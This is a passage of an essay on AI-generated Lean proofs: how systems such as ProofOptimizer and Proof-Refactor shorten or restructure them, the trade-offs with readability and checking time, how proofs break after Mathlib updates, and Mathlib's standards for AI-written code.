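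The procedure kept the statement of every intermediate theorem, so it couldn't remove an unnecessary lemma or reorganise the argument. The token count also excluded those statements. A system that could change the lemmas might therefore shorten the proofs much further.

### Checking time and later training

Shortening a proof usually made it faster to check. Of the 75 PutnamBench proofs, 50 had a speed-up of more than 10%, and 22 of more than 50%. But the proof of Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO lost 44% of its tokens and only about 2% of its checking time.

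Some proofs became much slower to check. One miniF2F problem asks for a proof that m + n ≥ 72 when m and n have greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112. The original proof tries each value of m up to 71 and calls `omega`, which eliminates all but two of them before Lean has to consider n. ProofOptimizer removed the `omega` call, which saved tokens but made Lean try every combination of m and n. Checking time rose from 4.9 seconds to 74.6.

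Heather Macbeth suggested optimising for heartbeats, Lean's count of the work it does, instead of length. With this objective, no miniF2F proof became noticeably slower, and 138 of the 194 sped up by more than 10%, compared with 114 before. The proofs averaged 96 tokens instead of 75, so optimising for heartbeats seems to keep most of the reduction in length.

The team then tested whether shorter proofs make better training data. They trained two copies of a model on the same problems, one with Goedel-Prover-V2's proofs (147 tokens on average) and the other with shortened versions (85 tokens). The copy trained on the shortened proofs did about 2% better on miniF2F. The team calls this experiment preliminary, and it needs repeating because the difference is small.

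### One proof before and after

One of the printed examples starts with three equations:

3a + b + c = −3, a + 3b + c = 9, a + b + 3c = 19.

The task is to prove that abc = −56. Goedel-Prover-V2's proof has 214 tokens and 11 named claims, some nested inside others. This is its outline, with the proofs of the claims left out:

```lean
have h3 : b = a + 6 := …
have h4 : c = a + 11 := …
have h5 : a = -4 := …
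have h6 : b = 2 := …
have h7 : c = 7 := …
have h8 : a * b * c = -56 := …
exact h8
```

ProofOptimizer reduced it to 11 tokens:

```lean
have : a = -4 := by linarith
subst_vars
nlinarith
```

The first line finds a, the second replaces a with −4 everywhere, and the third proves what is left. Most of the original proof was unnecessary. For instance, it proves b = a + 6 using two smaller claims that `linarith` doesn't need. But the new version also leaves out b = 2 and c = 7, which a reader would use to check the answer.

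A version in between could be:

```lean
have ha : a = -4 := by linarith
have hb : b = 2 := by linarith
have hc : c = 7 := by linarith
rw [ha, hb, hc]
norm_num
```

This proof has 37 tokens, about a sixth of the original, and is easy to follow. But by ProofOptimizer's measure, it is more than three times as bad as the 11-token proof.

### When shorter is clearer

In other cases, the shorter proof is better for a reader too. Putnam 1968 A1 asks for a proof that the integral of x⁴(1 − x)⁴/(1 + x²) from 0 to 1 is 22/7 − π. The main step is to divide the polynomials, which turns the expression inside the integral into

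x⁶ − 4x⁵ + 5x⁴ − 4x² + 4 − 4/(1 + x²).

The polynomial part integrates to 22/7 and the last term to −π. Goedel-Prover-V2's proof uses this identity, but surrounds it with continuity proofs for various functions and repeated evaluations of the same integrals. ProofOptimizer cut the proof from 1,097 tokens to 76. The short version states the identity, proves it, and leaves the integration to Lean's standard tactics, so the proof's one idea is easy to find.

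ProofOptimizer also did well on Problem 6 from the 1983 IMO, the triangle inequality that Macbeth used in her talk. Goedel-Prover-V2's proof was a single `nlinarith` call with 18 hints, and ProofOptimizer kept six of them. Three are proofs that the product of two brackets such as a + b − c and c + a − b is positive, and the other three are proofs that (a − b)², (b − c)² and (c − a)² are at least zero. The expression in Macbeth's version is built from exactly these products and squares. The reader still has to work out which product goes with which square, but no longer has to guess which of the 18 hints matter. Checking time also fell from 5.6 seconds to 1.2.

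Putnam 2015 A2 had the opposite result. In the sequence 1, 2, 7, 26, 97, 362, …, each term is four times the previous one minus the one before that. The task is to find an odd prime that divides term 2015, counting from term 0, and the Lean statement supplies the answer, 181. The original proof first shows that, modulo 181, each term is the negative of the term ten places earlier. Since term 5 is 362 = 2 × 181, terms 15, 25 and so on up to 2015 are also multiples of 181.

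The shortened proof has 82 tokens instead of 324. It directly proves that 181 divides every tenth term from term 5 onwards, using `omega` for the step from one of these terms to the next. The steps are easy to follow, but the proof no longer includes the fact about reversed signs, which explains why the pattern continues.

In ProofOptimizer, removing a claim that Lean doesn't need improves the score, even if the claim helps explain the proof. On miniF2F, many proofs shrank to a single call to an automated tactic. This hardly matters for a routine calculation, but a harder proof can easily lose the only claim that explains why it works.

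### Rewriting for structure

Several other systems try to improve more than length. ImProver, a 2024 system from Ahuja and colleagues, gave general models such as GPT-4o the proof state after each tactic and let the user choose what to optimise. *ImProver 2* trains a small model for each of three goals: fewer tactics, fewer named library lemmas, or more modularity (roughly, more separate subproofs). Macbeth suggested the idea behind the second goal.

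These scores have their own weaknesses. One of the paper's examples is a proof that one system of modal logic is no stronger than another. The original cites a library lemma, by which it is enough to compare the systems' axioms, and finishes with a short automated call. The version optimised for modularity has two named claims. The second, that the first system's axioms are included in the other's, is useful to see. The first only restates the library lemma for these two systems, so it raises the modularity score but gives the reader little information.

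The score for named lemmas can also reward dense steps. In another example, the rewritten proof replaces three named logical lemmas with general-purpose automation. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that a proof using `simp` or `omega` may still depend on many unnamed facts.

In *Lean Refactor*, a planning model marks the parts of a proof that could be simplified and rates the likely saving from each as high, medium or low. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) describes a program that keeps the best proof Lean has verified so far while an agent proposes replacements, then tries a series of fixed transformations on the best one.

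*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) assigns restyling to a separate agent, which is told to follow Mathlib's conventions without changing any statement. For example, the agent should write a chain of equations in Lean's `calc` format, because this shows the structure of the proof. Such a change could easily make a proof longer.

Fu and colleagues go furthest in treating length as secondary. They argue that length scores can favour golfing over useful lemmas. Their system, Proof-Refactor, works in four stages:

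1. It picks out parts of the proof that might be worth separating and turns them into standalone theorems.
2. It groups similar ones and designs more general lemmas to replace them.
3. It proves the new lemmas.
4. It rewrites the original proof to use them.

The team compared Proof-Refactor with Claude Code running an existing refactoring command. Both used Claude Opus 4.6 as their main model, but Proof-Refactor could also call Gemini 3.1 Pro. An AI judge scored the results for structure, quality of lemma statements, choice of tactics, reuse and readability.

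| Proofs | Method | Words removed | Readability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam 2025 (12) | Existing command | 8.3% | 3.99 |
| Putnam 2025 (12) | Proof-Refactor | 4.5% | 4.26 |
| PutnamBench (96) | Existing command | 4.0% | 3.67 |
| PutnamBench (96) | Proof-Refactor | 6.5% | 4.18 |

Removing more words went with a better readability score on PutnamBench but a worse one on the 2025 problems. If the judge's scores are reliable, length is a poor guide to which of two refactored proofs is easier to read. The reported scores don't include the original proofs, so they don't show how much either method improved readability.

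### Evidence from human readers

Fu and colleagues also asked for a human review of 28 problems, using the same scoring guide as the AI judge. The human and AI verdicts on which refactoring was better matched for 21 problems (75%). Guessing would give about 50% if every comparison had a winner. So the judge's verdicts are related to human opinion, but too weakly to settle small differences in the scores.

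Of these experiments, only this one reports human judgements of the rewritten proofs, and it didn't test whether readers understood them. The ProofOptimizer team talked with mathematicians about what makes a proof simple, but measured length and checking time.

A more direct test would give readers unlabeled copies of the original, shortest and restructured versions of the same proof, and ask them to explain the main idea or find a false claim inserted on purpose. It could show, for example, whether the missing b = 2 and c = 7 slow readers down.

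### Is cleaning up easier than proving?

These experiments bear on a disagreement from the day after AlphaProof's announcement. In Wieser's thread, Kevin Lacker suggested giving such systems a separate mode for simplifying proofs. Andy Jiang thought one could probably train another network to do this, and that it would be easier than finding the proofs. Jason Rute agreed that refactoring a correct proof was "likely much easier than making a new proof", since language models are good at style.

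Jason Gross objected with an example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A proof that covers only numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰ could check every case. Shortening it to the length of the theorem's real proof would surely be about as hard as discovering the real proof.

Rute replied that he had meant making a proof more idiomatic and understandable, not replacing it with a completely different one, and Gross said that made sense. They had mostly been discussing different tasks, and the later experiments support each of them on the task he had in mind.

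Jiang and Rute were right about redundant steps. A simple program can delete some of them, and a fairly small model can remove far more from proofs that a larger model wrote. Shortening can take a lot of work, as much as 3,000 hours per IMO problem, and it gets harder as proofs get longer. But the model starts with a correct proof and can keep it if Lean rejects the shorter version.

They were probably right about restyling too, although the evidence is weaker. Proof-Refactor can separate out lemmas, state them more generally and rebuild the proof around them. Fu and colleagues found that most of the new lemmas were small, and that the original proof usually supplied the idea for proving them. Lean can't check whether the result is good style, so that requires a separate judge.

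Neither experiment really tested Gross's point about new arguments, because ProofOptimizer kept every intermediate statement in the IMO proofs and Proof-Refactor starts from pieces of the existing proof. On shorter problems, ProofOptimizer sometimes changed the method. For one about remainders, it replaced a check of 448 separate values with a single call to `omega`, which Goedel-Prover-V2 hadn't found in 64 attempts. But `omega` was already available and built for this kind of problem, so the model only had to choose it.

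Shortening can also turn a structured argument into brute force. A problem from the 1984 AIME, an American competition, gives a sequence in which each term is one more than the last. The first 98 terms add up to 137, and the task is to show that the even-numbered ones add up to 93. Goedel-Prover-V2's proof writes each term as a starting value plus its position, uses the total of 137 to find the starting value, and adds up the even-numbered terms. ProofOptimizer's version uses one tactic to write out both sums term by term and another to solve the resulting equations. It takes 10.8 seconds to check, compared with 0.9 seconds for the original proof.

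A person could write a clearer proof than either of these. Each odd-numbered term is one less than the even-numbered term after it, and there are 49 such pairs, so the odd-numbered terms add up to 49 less than the even-numbered ones. Since all the terms add up to 137, the even-numbered ones add up to (137 + 49)/2 = 93. ProofOptimizer's goal of shortening proofs did not favor this argument, because its brute-force proof has only five tokens and a proof that explained the pairing would almost certainly be longer.

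## What happens when machine-found proofs are maintained and reused

A proof's style matters mainly when someone needs the proof again. Lean and Mathlib keep changing, so anyone who wants to build on an old proof has to keep it working.

### A proof that stopped compiling

On 15 November 2025, three days after the AlphaProof paper came out, Timothy Chow wrote in Wieser's thread about the paper that he had pasted the proof of Putnam 2018 B5 into Lean and got an error at `field_simp only`. Alex Meiburg replied that the `field_simp` tactic was now substantially different and suggested `simp only [field]`. Wieser explained how to find the versions of Lean and Mathlib that the paper used. Nobody in the thread reported whether either fix worked.

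The main job of `field_simp` is to clear denominators, for example by turning x/2 = y/3 into 3x = 2y. According to Mathlib's documentation for the old version, the tactic did this by calling `simp` with a special list of rewriting rules. Users could add rules of their own, even ones that had nothing to do with fractions. AlphaProof did so in this line:

```lean
field_simp only [R, …, AffineMap.lineMap_apply, deriv] at *
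```

The goal at this point contains no fractions. `R` is AlphaProof's name for f along the line between two points. The tactic replaced `R` with its definition so the next tactic could apply the chain rule.

By September 2025, Mathlib had a new `field_simp` that deals only with fractions. Its documentation lists no form with the word `only`, which probably explains Chow's error. Deleting the word wouldn't have been enough, because the new version uses the terms in brackets only to show that denominators are positive or nonzero and would have left `R` unchanged.

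After an update, the same tactics may build a different proof term or fail to build one. This is no reason to doubt the theorem, because the old version of Lean still accepts the old proof.

### Human proofs break too

The new `field_simp` also broke many human proofs. Heather Macbeth, who helped write it, said in the forum thread *PR for new field_simp implementation* (Rothgang, 2025) that switching to a `simp` call with the new `field` option fixed about 80% of the broken cases, and that her team handled the rest individually. The new version is much faster. In Macbeth's test on one geometry theorem, it needed 2,979 heartbeats instead of 19,983.

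Some human authors had used the old tactic the way AlphaProof did. While updating a project on the prime number theorem, Ruben Van de Velde had to change `field_simp [F, f, f']` to `simp [F, f, f']; field_simp`. In a few places the proof broke well below the tactic that caused the failure, so he had to scroll up to find it.

Other proofs broke for different reasons. One by Michael Stoll failed because the new tactic doesn't handle variable exponents, as in (c/M)ⁿ. Zhang (2025) found in *field_simp doesn't work as well in version 4.23 as it did in* that even a proof that ½ + ½ = 1 now needs a second tactic. Macbeth explained that `field_simp` reduces an equation to the form A = B, but has never guaranteed which A and B it will produce. The proof is finished if the two sides come out identical, but if they are equal and look different, the `ring` tactic has to finish it.

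An update to `simp` can also break a proof. *Regression* (Mitra, 2026) reports that a short proof about lists stopped working after an update of Lean and Mathlib. `simp` could no longer close one of the goals, but `rw [getElem_cons_zero]`, which names the exact rule to apply, still could. However, a later version of Mathlib may rename the rule, which would also break the proof. The maintainers reduce that risk by leaving hints in the library about what has changed.

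AlphaProof's style probably makes its proofs more fragile than most. Its proof of Putnam 2000 A1 refers to facts by names that `aesop` generated, so it would fail if an update to `aesop` changed those names. Dense steps are also hard to repair, because a failed `nlinarith` call gives little indication of which part of the argument no longer works.

Longer proofs are also more likely to break after an update. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of breaking each call to an automated tactic, independently of the others. A proof with ten calls then has about a 10% chance of breaking, and one with 100 calls has about a 63% chance. But if each call proves a small, named claim, the person repairing the proof at least knows what the broken step has to prove.

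Chow's experience shows that an AlphaProof proof can break within a couple of years, but not how often this happens. People are also more likely to post about proofs that fail than about ones that still work. Macbeth's 80% doesn't measure the breakage rate either, since it describes how easily her team could repair proofs that had already broken. A fair test would compare machine and human proofs of the same theorems, written for the same version of Lean, by counting how many fail after an update and measuring how long they take to fix.

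### What Mathlib's reviewers ask for

Much of Mathlib's strictness comes from the need to keep its code working through updates. According to Mathlib's statement of its values, the maintainers take responsibility for new code indefinitely, including any repairs that later changes require. Their slogan is "zero sorrys is a starting point, not an end point", where `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

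Reviewers look at much more than whether Lean accepts the code. They want theorems to assume as little and conclude as much as possible, so that others can use them in many situations. They expect a new definition to come with lemmas about it and a long theorem to be split into many small ones. They also check that the code runs quickly and that the author has outlined any proof longer than about 50 lines.

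They don't ask for short proofs as such. The maintainers state that cutting lines or characters is not a goal, and that a better proof is often longer. Mathlib's *Pull Request Review Guide* allows golfing as long as the proof stays readable. (A pull request is a proposed change to the library.)

Proofs do often get shorter during review, however. In one example from the guide, a contributor proved a result about algebras by induction in ten lines. A reviewer asked whether the contributor could use an existing lemma, `Algebra.adjoin_le`, and the new proof took three lines. ProofOptimizer might also find such a lemma, but it would score a dense tactic call that saved the same seven lines just as highly.

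Human contributions also need this kind of revision. In *MATHLIBPR*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) collected 15,895 versions of Mathlib pull requests that had passed Lean's checks. Of these, 4,486 (28%) were later revised or never merged. This share isn't a rejection rate, because the team selected particular versions of each pull request. It also doesn't describe AI-written code specifically, because the data cover all contributors.

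Xie and colleagues also asked AI systems to predict which versions were ready to merge. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, approved 92% of the accepted versions but recognised only 12% of those that weren't ready. GPT-5.4 would have been little use for filtering out poor contributions, though newer models may do better.

### The rules on AI-written code

Mathlib's contribution guide allows AI-written code if contributors disclose which tools they used and how, understand all the code, and can vouch for it. The maintainers say that, as of March 2026, AI-written code falls short of their standards "by a large margin". They warn that a pull request from somebody who doesn't want to learn Lean can take them more effort than it is worth.

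Reviewing time is scarce at Mathlib. Xie and colleagues cite a Mathlib roadmap that reports a backlog of roughly 300 pull requests and a median wait of about two weeks. Many contributors also learn to write good Lean through review, and many reviewers will only review work by human authors.

Under these rules, contributors should work out what a proof like AlphaProof's induction on 12 does before submitting it, and they would probably delete the induction once they had.

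### The sphere-packing code

The best-documented rewriting of machine-written Lean is from a sphere-packing project. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that an arrangement called the E₈ lattice packs equal spheres as densely as possible in eight dimensions. She and Sidharth Hariharan began formalising the proof in 2024. In February 2026 Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., finished the formalisation in five days, working from the team's code and detailed written plan.

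Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, report that Gauss expanded the project from about 20,000 lines to 80,000. Compression and refactoring then reduced it to 60,000. The team found this clean-up harder than generating the proof.

Other accounts give different sizes. Math, Inc. (2026) reported using Gauss to cut its code from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000. The mathematician David Loeffler gave 200,000 lines before the clean-up and 50,000 after it in his slides *Formalizing modular forms* (2026). The counts may cover different sets of files, or the code at different stages.

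Hariharan and colleagues rewrote Gauss's code for several reasons. Gauss repeated similar passages where a person would have written one reusable lemma. It introduced many small definitions with few or no lemmas about them. Some of its proofs ran to hundreds of lines, and others established trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2 or special cases of results already in Mathlib. The long proofs are hard to maintain and slow to compile, and the duplicated results make the library bigger without adding new mathematics.

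Gauss also proved a general theorem about modular forms, the functions used in Viazovska's argument. The team had planned this theorem, which has wider uses, but didn't strictly need it for sphere packing. Loeffler described the quality of the cleaned-up code as "not brilliant (but not terrible either)".

When Hariharan and colleagues wrote their paper, they were still bringing the code up to Mathlib's standards and checking how closely it followed the intended argument. They expected they might replace some of the proofs. In a passage they quote, Jeremy Avigad points out that nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. The participants wanted to understand the proof better and build a library for later work, so getting Lean to accept a complete proof met only part of their aim.

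### Small merges and separate libraries

Some machine-found proofs have made it into Mathlib. In the thread *Disclosure of AI tools in PRs* (Tao, 2026), Chris Henson said Mathlib had credited Harmonic's Aristotle as a co-author of some changes. Pietro Monticone said he kept a record of which proofs he had written himself and which he had golfed by hand after Aristotle found them. Xie and colleagues mention another system, MathlibLemma, which looks for useful lemmas missing from Mathlib. Mathlib has accepted some of MathlibLemma's results too, although the system's developers acknowledge that its proofs need human review first.

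These reports show that machine-found proofs can meet Mathlib's standards, at least after people have worked on them, but they don't give sizes or acceptance rates.

Another option is to keep AI-written code in its own library. Tau Ceti is one such library, supported by the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib. People decide what mathematics it should cover, and AI systems write and review the code. A program regularly proposes moving the library to a recent version of Mathlib, and AI systems repair whatever breaks before the update goes through. The project won't submit its code to Mathlib, but Mathlib's contributors may adapt it.

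Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin had earlier proposed a much more permissive library called "merely-true" but never launched it. It would have accepted AI-written proofs without human review and deleted any file that failed to compile after an update, in the hope that somebody would repair and restore it. The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, liked the proposal overall but worried that large parts of the library would regularly vanish.

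Length would still matter in a library that only machines maintain. In Buzzard's 2026 thread, Anne Baanen pointed out that huge files would need a lot of powerful computers to compile. Matthew Ballard added that giant proofs fill up the limited amount of text an AI agent can work with at once, so the agent performs worse. He thought AI systems would improve at formal mathematics if developers gave them an incentive to write tighter, more idiomatic proofs.

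### When an unread proof is enough

The best argument for not worrying about these problems comes from Morrison, in Wieser's thread about the IMO. Morrison argued that reliable confirmation of a smaller statement is useful even if nobody can follow the proof, and suggested thinking of a prover as a "magic signal that a minor conjecture is true". Without one, a mathematician might spend weeks on a statement that turns out to be false.

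When the only question is whether a statement is true, it doesn't matter if the proof breaks a year later, because the mathematician already has the answer and the old version of Lean can still check the proof. A disproof is just as useful. But if the prover finds neither, the mathematician learns much less, because AlphaProof failed on about a quarter of the algebra and number theory problems in its IMO benchmark even at its largest computing budget.

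The formal statement also has to mean what the mathematician intended. Lean can't check this, so a person still has to read the statement and its definitions. In his thread, Buzzard said this wouldn't take much time, while Henson said he spent significant effort on it whenever he knew AI had been involved.

An unread proof is much less useful to someone who wants to extend the result. For example, a reader might want to know whether the approach used for the 2020 IMO inequality, which AlphaProof proved in two tactics, would work for five numbers instead of four. The human proof given earlier needs each of the four brackets to be at least a + 2b + 3c + 4d. When the four numbers all equal 0.25, both sides are 2.5, so this condition is only just met. With five numbers all equal to 0.2, each bracket is only 2.6, while a + 2b + 3c + 4d + 5e is 3. This argument therefore fails for five numbers,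 although the inequality itself may still be true.

AlphaProof's `nlinarith` call doesn't show any of this. A mathematician could ask AlphaProof to prove the five-number version separately, and if provers become cheap enough, asking again may often be easier than understanding the first proof. But they would still have only a list of true statements, without the method that connects them.

A much larger example came in June 2026, when Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had steered ChatGPT to a complete formalisation of a counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős. Kevin Buzzard described the result in a blog post, *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. ChatGPT generated 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, while Mathlib took nine years to reach 2.3 million. Buzzard called the code "sometimes horrible, although sometimes decent", but soon realised it contained proofs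 of some very hard theorems in number theory.

Readers can trust the counterexample without reading all 1.2 million lines, provided its statement and definitions are right. But anyone who wants to use the number theory elsewhere has to find the relevant theorems, check their definitions, and perhaps restate them more generally. Hariharan and colleagues were still doing that kind of work on a twentieth as many lines (60,000).
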